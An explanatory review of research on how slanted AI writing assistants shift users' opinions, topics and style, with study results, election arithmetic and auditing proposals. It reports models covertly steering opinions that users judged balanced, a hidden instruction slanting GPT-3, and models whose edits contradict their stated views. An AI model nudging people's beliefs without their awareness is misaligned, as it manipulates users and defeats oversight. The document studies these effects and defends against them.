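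**Biased scanning** is the explanation that fits the results best. Someone who writes in support of a position searches their memory for points in its favour, and those points come to mind first when the survey asks for their opinion. This can account for shifts among people who refused every suggestion, provided the suggestions set off the search. It also explains why a list read in advance had less effect, if reading arguments prompts less searching than writing does. A warning about bias wouldn't remove thoughts the writer already had, and a warning given beforehand would help only if it changed where the writer looked for ideas. Nobody tested this explanation directly in these studies. One test would be to ask participants, after they write, to list the arguments they remember, and see whether the balance of the list predicts their change of opinion.

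### What happens while people write

*Reactive Writers*, a study of the writing process by Bhat and colleagues, gives some idea of how suggestions could start such a search. The researchers recruited 19 people in the US and UK to write about social media with a favourable or critical assistant. Right after writing, each person watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it when a suggestion appeared and asked what they had been thinking. The researchers then looked for related patterns in 1,291 sessions logged during the 2023 experiment.

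They describe three stages, beginning with attention capture. Participants usually started with their own ideas, but a suggestion appeared within a second or two of a pause, while they were still working out the next sentence. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and tried to type fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

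According to the logs, suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of an average session of around 250 seconds. From the control group's pauses, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. They attribute the difference of roughly 40 seconds to participants reading and judging the suggestions, and think the actual time spent on this was higher.

In the second stage, agreement-governed inclusion, the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion. Participants decided mainly by whether they agreed with it, though for some it was enough that it didn't contradict what they had planned to say. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant,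 and then began pressing tab without reading the whole sentence.

Warnings may have failed because the bias is in which sentences the model offers. A person who checks each suggestion for truth can accept only accurate sentences and still end up with a one-sided essay. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose what the assistant proposed.

In the third stage, post-hoc personalisation, writers adapt the idea to their own voice and experience. One participant accepted a general statement that social media connects people around the world, then felt a need to explain why they agreed and wrote about their own life. They drew on their own memory to support the model's suggestion, which is very close to what biased scanning describes. Another participant, who had a critical assistant, recalled, "I started thinking less about the pros".

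Rejected suggestions could also shape the text. Two participants disliked the assistant's claims so much that they wrote counterarguments. Their subject still came from the model, but they were presumably not moving towards its opinion. The researchers call the whole pattern reactive writing, in which people judge the AI's suggestions instead of first forming their own ideas. It can explain a change in what people write about more easily than a change in which side they take.

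The interviews are weakened by their method, because the interviewer stopped the replay at suggestions and asked about them, which would make suggestions seem central to almost anyone's account. People also can't always say what caused their thoughts, as the participants who denied any influence show.

### How far the topics followed the suggestions

For the logged sessions, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' writing into 20 topics, such as loneliness or global connectivity. They then compared how often each topic appeared in the suggestions and in the finished posts. "Addiction and distraction", for instance, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text written with it.

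Across all topics and both assistants, the frequency of a topic in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its frequency in the posts (R² = 0.85), and 51% of the variation in the text people typed themselves. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in the post. Writers typed 1.95 of those words themselves, so much of the association is in text they did not accept from the assistant.

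Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic would appear in the post by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only the text people typed themselves. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of posts, these odds ratios mean an increase to about 50% and 29%, respectively.

The assistant's influence can't fully explain these numbers. Suggestions and posts would match to some extent without it, since language models learn from human writing and tend to raise the same subjects people do. The suggestions also continued what the writer had already typed. Someone who began a sentence about bullying would probably get a suggestion about bullying, and would probably have written about it anyway. People who wrote for longer had time both to see more suggestions and to write more words. Bhat and colleagues say their work is "not strictly causal".

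The comparison between groups is better evidence, because people were assigned to groups at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with family and friends. A writer's own habits can't explain that difference. However, the researchers excluded incomplete logs and people with unusual writing or pause times, which removed about 9% of the control group but 17% of those with an assistant, so the groups may be less alike than they were at the start.

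The logs are from 2023, so they aren't a second demonstration that opinions shifted. The researchers also didn't test whether people whose topics changed more had larger changes in opinion, so reactive writing remains only a plausible explanation for the shift.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that designers use inline completions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put suggestions that could change the topic or stance in a sidebar. An experiment that showed people the same biased arguments in a sidebar while they wrote would test that advice. It would also show how much of the difference between the assistant and the static list was due to timing.

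## What does Naaman fear, and how well does the evidence support it?

Naaman's public warnings have grown more specific since his group began these experiments. In May 2023 he told Waldron that AI models could bring "shifts in language and opinions" as well as efficiency and creativity. The next month he warned that sentence completion "may create cultural and political biases", according to *AI sentence completion systems affect the user's mindset* (2023), from Technion, the Israeli university that runs an institute with Cornell.

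By March 2026, after the second set of experiments was published, Naaman was calling the influence of chatbots "the subtlest of manipulations". He told Science News that few people realise chatbots push them to think a certain way. He said AI could homogenize "our words and creativity, but also our thoughts", and could swing a close election, for which "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". In a statement quoted by Scientific American, he said that "bias explicitly built into AI interactions is a very plausible scenario". As a precaution, he writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help, because then "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine".

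The evidence most directly supports Naaman's worry that people are influenced without noticing, since most participants in both of his group's studies thought the slanted suggestions were balanced. His other concerns go beyond what those experiments tested.

### Could someone build in a slant?

Making a language model opinionated would take little effort. In 2023, two lines of hidden text were enough to make GPT-3 favor one side. Some evidence suggests that a company's instructions can also bias a product already in use. On the social network X, the "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to add context to a user's post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave Grok a set of human-written posts about abortion, following the feature's published implementation. Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than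 with pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model.

They don't show that anyone at X wanted this result. But some developers have been open about wanting a slant. Waldron reported in 2023 that some organizations planned a more conservative alternative to ChatGPT. None of these cases involves a writing assistant that secretly favours a party, which would go a step further. "Very plausible" seems a fair description of the risk.

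### Ordinary models

Even a model without the strong slant of the AI assistants in the laboratory experiments can change how an opinion comes across. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues found this in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, the UK study in which people seldom edited the paragraphs that AI wrote for them. The researchers used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT and didn't instruct them to take a side. About 10,000 readers rated the writers' own paragraphs and the AI-assisted ones without knowing which was which.

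On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, yet they preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

The researchers then showed 669 new writers a pop-up disclaimer, which in some cases stated that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers had to acknowledge the disclaimer before editing the paragraph and again before choosing between its two versions, but it had no reliable effect on how often they edited or which version they preferred. This is evidence against the idea that warnings fail only because they come at the wrong moment, although the study did not measure whether the writers' own views changed.

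It also shows how much Naaman's habit of writing first might protect someone. Every participant had written a full paragraph before seeing the AI's version. When the model received that paragraph to improve, the average distortion across the rating scales was 6.0 points, compared with 10.5 when it received only a number for the writer's stance. Writing first preserves the writer's original idea, but a later AI edit can still change how it sounds to other people.

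*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether reading AI-generated text changes people's opinions. Its 1,912 American participants read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

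On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47. The effect size was d = 0.14, half that of summaries the researchers had deliberately given a liberal framing (d = 0.28). By the conversion used earlier for the 2023 survey, a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time.

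This result is less secure than it looks. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was none. Either each group shifted too little to detect, or part of the overall difference is due to chance. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either, so the study measures the effect of GPT-4o's framing relative to Wikipedia's. Even so, it is the closest of these studies to a test of whether an ordinary model shifts opinion, and it suggests that such a model may shift opinion slightly.

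### Would rival models cancel out?

The models tested so far mostly lean the same way, so their effects on the average opinion may not offset each other, as they might if some leaned left and others right. In the UK study, no two models produced significant distortions in opposite directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning, scored the results with text classifiers, and found largely similar biases across families.

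But a shared bias isn't necessarily partisan. The UK writers seemed more extreme on whichever side they already stood, which would make the two sides look further apart to readers without favouring either. In the other study, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every topic in one dataset except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the bias may be a tendency to sound positive.

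Tsirtsis and colleagues also used a mathematical model to work out how a consistent bias could affect a network of people who read one another's posts. Opinions in the model run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each person repeatedly updates their opinion to a weighted average, with weight λ on their starting opinion and 1 − λ on the opinions they see in other people's posts. The AI alters each post before others read it, changing an opinion x to mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and 1 − m is the strength of its pull towards that position.

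Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.8, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way there. A post from someone at 0.5 will read as 0.53. If people put a weight of 0.2 on their starting opinion, they settle at the value of x that solves

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8),

which is about 0.586. A nudge of 0.03 per post has become a shift of 0.086 in what everyone believes, because people respond to posts by others whom earlier posts have already moved. If they put a weight of 0.6 on their starting opinion instead, they settle at about 0.519, and the final shift is smaller than the original nudge.

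So the network can amplify or dampen the bias, depending on how stubborn people are. The calculation also assumes that every post passes through the same AI, though the researchers relax this in their simulations. The calculation makes Naaman's worry about scale coherent, but it can't establish the real values of λ and m.

### Sameness of words and of thoughts

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which the assistant had no hidden instruction to favour a culture. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive short suggestions from GPT-4o. The most common suggestions for food and festivals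 included pizza, sushi and Christmas. When the researchers told the model to "Give American suggestions", it behaved much as it did without the instruction.

With AI, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. They chose Western items more often and sometimes described their own food and festivals as an outsider would. About 53% of the text in the Indians' assisted essays came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans, so some of the convergence comes from the model's text appearing in many people's essays.

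Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, which the researchers took as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. They report a large and significant difference, but they ran the test on 100 resamples of the same essays, treating each as new data. Based on the actual number of essays, the margin of error for the four-point gap is about 12 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

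In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), 200 people introduced themselves with help from a model biased toward certain topics. The researchers, including Naaman, concluded that such tools "may change the topics their users talk about". This fits the finding by Bhat and colleagues that suggested topics also turned up in sentences people typed themselves.

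The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the petition site Change.org. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Writers in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before writers in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), which Naaman co-wrote, uses this gap as a natural experiment, drawing on 1.5 million petitions. It measures how petitions changed in the three countries that got full access first and subtracts the change in Australia over the same weeks, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally.

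Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110. In titles, simple verbs such as "stop" became somewhat less common, while words like "implement" and "establish" became more common. Average similarity between pairs of petitions rose by 0.056, from 0.240, on a scale from −1 to 1. Real users chose whether to use this tool, and the researchers estimate that it wrote over half of the petitions in the weeks when only some countries had it.

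These studies support Naaman's fear about sameness of words much better than his fear about sameness of thought. They compared finished texts, and a person can submit a standard-sounding petition while holding the same opinion as before. His group's attitude experiments found that opinions moved towards the model's position, but the average can shift without the range of views narrowing. To test for sameness of thought, researchers would need to give many people the same ordinary assistant and check whether their opinions, measured without it, became more alike.

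### Different petitions, same results

Changing what people publish may also matter less than expected. Independent raters found the Change.org petitions written with access to the tool much better written (d = 0.96) and much more persuasive (d = 0.86). Yet the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The tool may not have reduced comments, but it is unlikely to have increased them much.

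Corpus and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The tool may have improved the petitions' style but not their substance, readers may have suspected AI, or writers may have felt less attached to petitions they hadn't really written and so shared them less. The researchers have some doubts about the second reason, since the site didn't tell readers that AI might be involved.

In the UK study, by contrast, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. That experiment gave each reader a paragraph, whereas someone has to promote a petition before it can persuade anyone. The Change.org result is a good reason to doubt that better prose automatically wins support, but it provides little evidence about the writers' own attitudes, which the researchers didn't measure.

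### Twenty thousand people in Pennsylvania

Naaman's election figure is simple arithmetic about close contests. Each voter who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so 20,000 switches change the margin by 40,000. That would change the result in Pennsylvania only if the margin there were smaller than 40,000, and it would change who becomes president only if Pennsylvania decided the national result.

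The harder part is getting from a writing assistant to 20,000 switched votes. As a rough guide,

votes switched = users × net share whose opinion shifts × share of the shift that lasts × share of shifted opinions that change a vote.

The 2023 experiment suggests 10% of people for the second term, which is probably too high for a real election issue and a less slanted model.

The third term is unknown for writing assistants. In 2023 Waldron reported that the team was studying how long the effects last, but the work covered here includes no published result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that roughly 40% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month, which can serve as a stand-in. The last term is a guess, since people seldom choose a candidate on one issue. The table shows, under different assumptions, how many voters would have to write about the issue with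 the same biased assistant.

| Share of the shift that lasts | Shifted opinions that change a vote | Users needed for 20,000 switches |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in 5 | 1 million |
| 40% | 1 in 5 | 2.5 million |
| 40% | 1 in 20 | 10 million |

Ten million is more people than vote in Pennsylvania. If a quarter of users had an equally strong assistant that leaned the other way, every number in the last column would double.

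Repeated use, and the effect of the posts on readers, could lower these numbers. A model could also favour a candidate directly, which removes the last step. It would then need to persuade only 1% of two million users. But his group's published experiments tested opinions on issues, not candidates, and nobody in them cast a vote. The claimed effect could happen in a very close race if a widely used tool were consistently biased, but the studies don't show how likely that is.

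### What he and his colleagues propose

Jakesch and colleagues argued in 2023 that the opinions built into language technologies "need to be monitored and engineered more carefully". They also called for more public discussion of how people could misuse these tools and how society should regulate them, which in practice means debating what opinions a model should produce.

The bias can be reduced, but writers then like the AI's text less. Röttger and colleagues first told the models to preserve the writer's stance, which didn't significantly reduce the extra extremity. They then generated several drafts and used models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, partly, it seems, because the chosen drafts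 also sounded less confident and less clear. Companies that compete for users therefore have little reason to adopt this method.

Monitoring is also difficult, because a model's answers to opinion questions may not show how it edits. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested gave positive answers about atheism but tended to make users' posts less favourable to it. An auditor would have to examine many of a model's actual edits and suggestions.

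Naaman is now helping to build tools for this kind of checking. He is one of the leaders of Rebuilding Trust, a Cornell project headed by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil. The project won a $10 million, multiyear award on October 29, 2026, according to *Cornell team wins $10M to build tools for trust and public debate* (2026). The team plans a toolkit that lets communities configure and test their own AI assistants, a tool to help them work through disputes over rules, and settings for trials with real people and simulated conversations. It also plans a benchmark that outsiders can use to check whether an AI system behaves as its makers say it does.

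Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, criticised the award because members of the selection committee could win, in a programme that received $17.25 million of public money. The funder, Laude Institute, lists David Rand, another of the project's leaders, on that committee. The criticism does not address whether the tools will work.

Laude Institute's *Rebuilding Trust In Civic Discourse* describes assistants that help people "articulate their views more clearly", AI moderators for group discussions, and an independent auditor that keeps the system neutral. An assistant that helps people put their views into words is the kind of tool that shifted opinions in Naaman's experiments, so the system's neutrality depends heavily on the auditor. The auditor can catch departures from the system's declared behaviour by comparing the two. But it will detect a bias that the developers never noticed, and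 so never declared, only if it collects suggestions from many users and counts how many favour each side.
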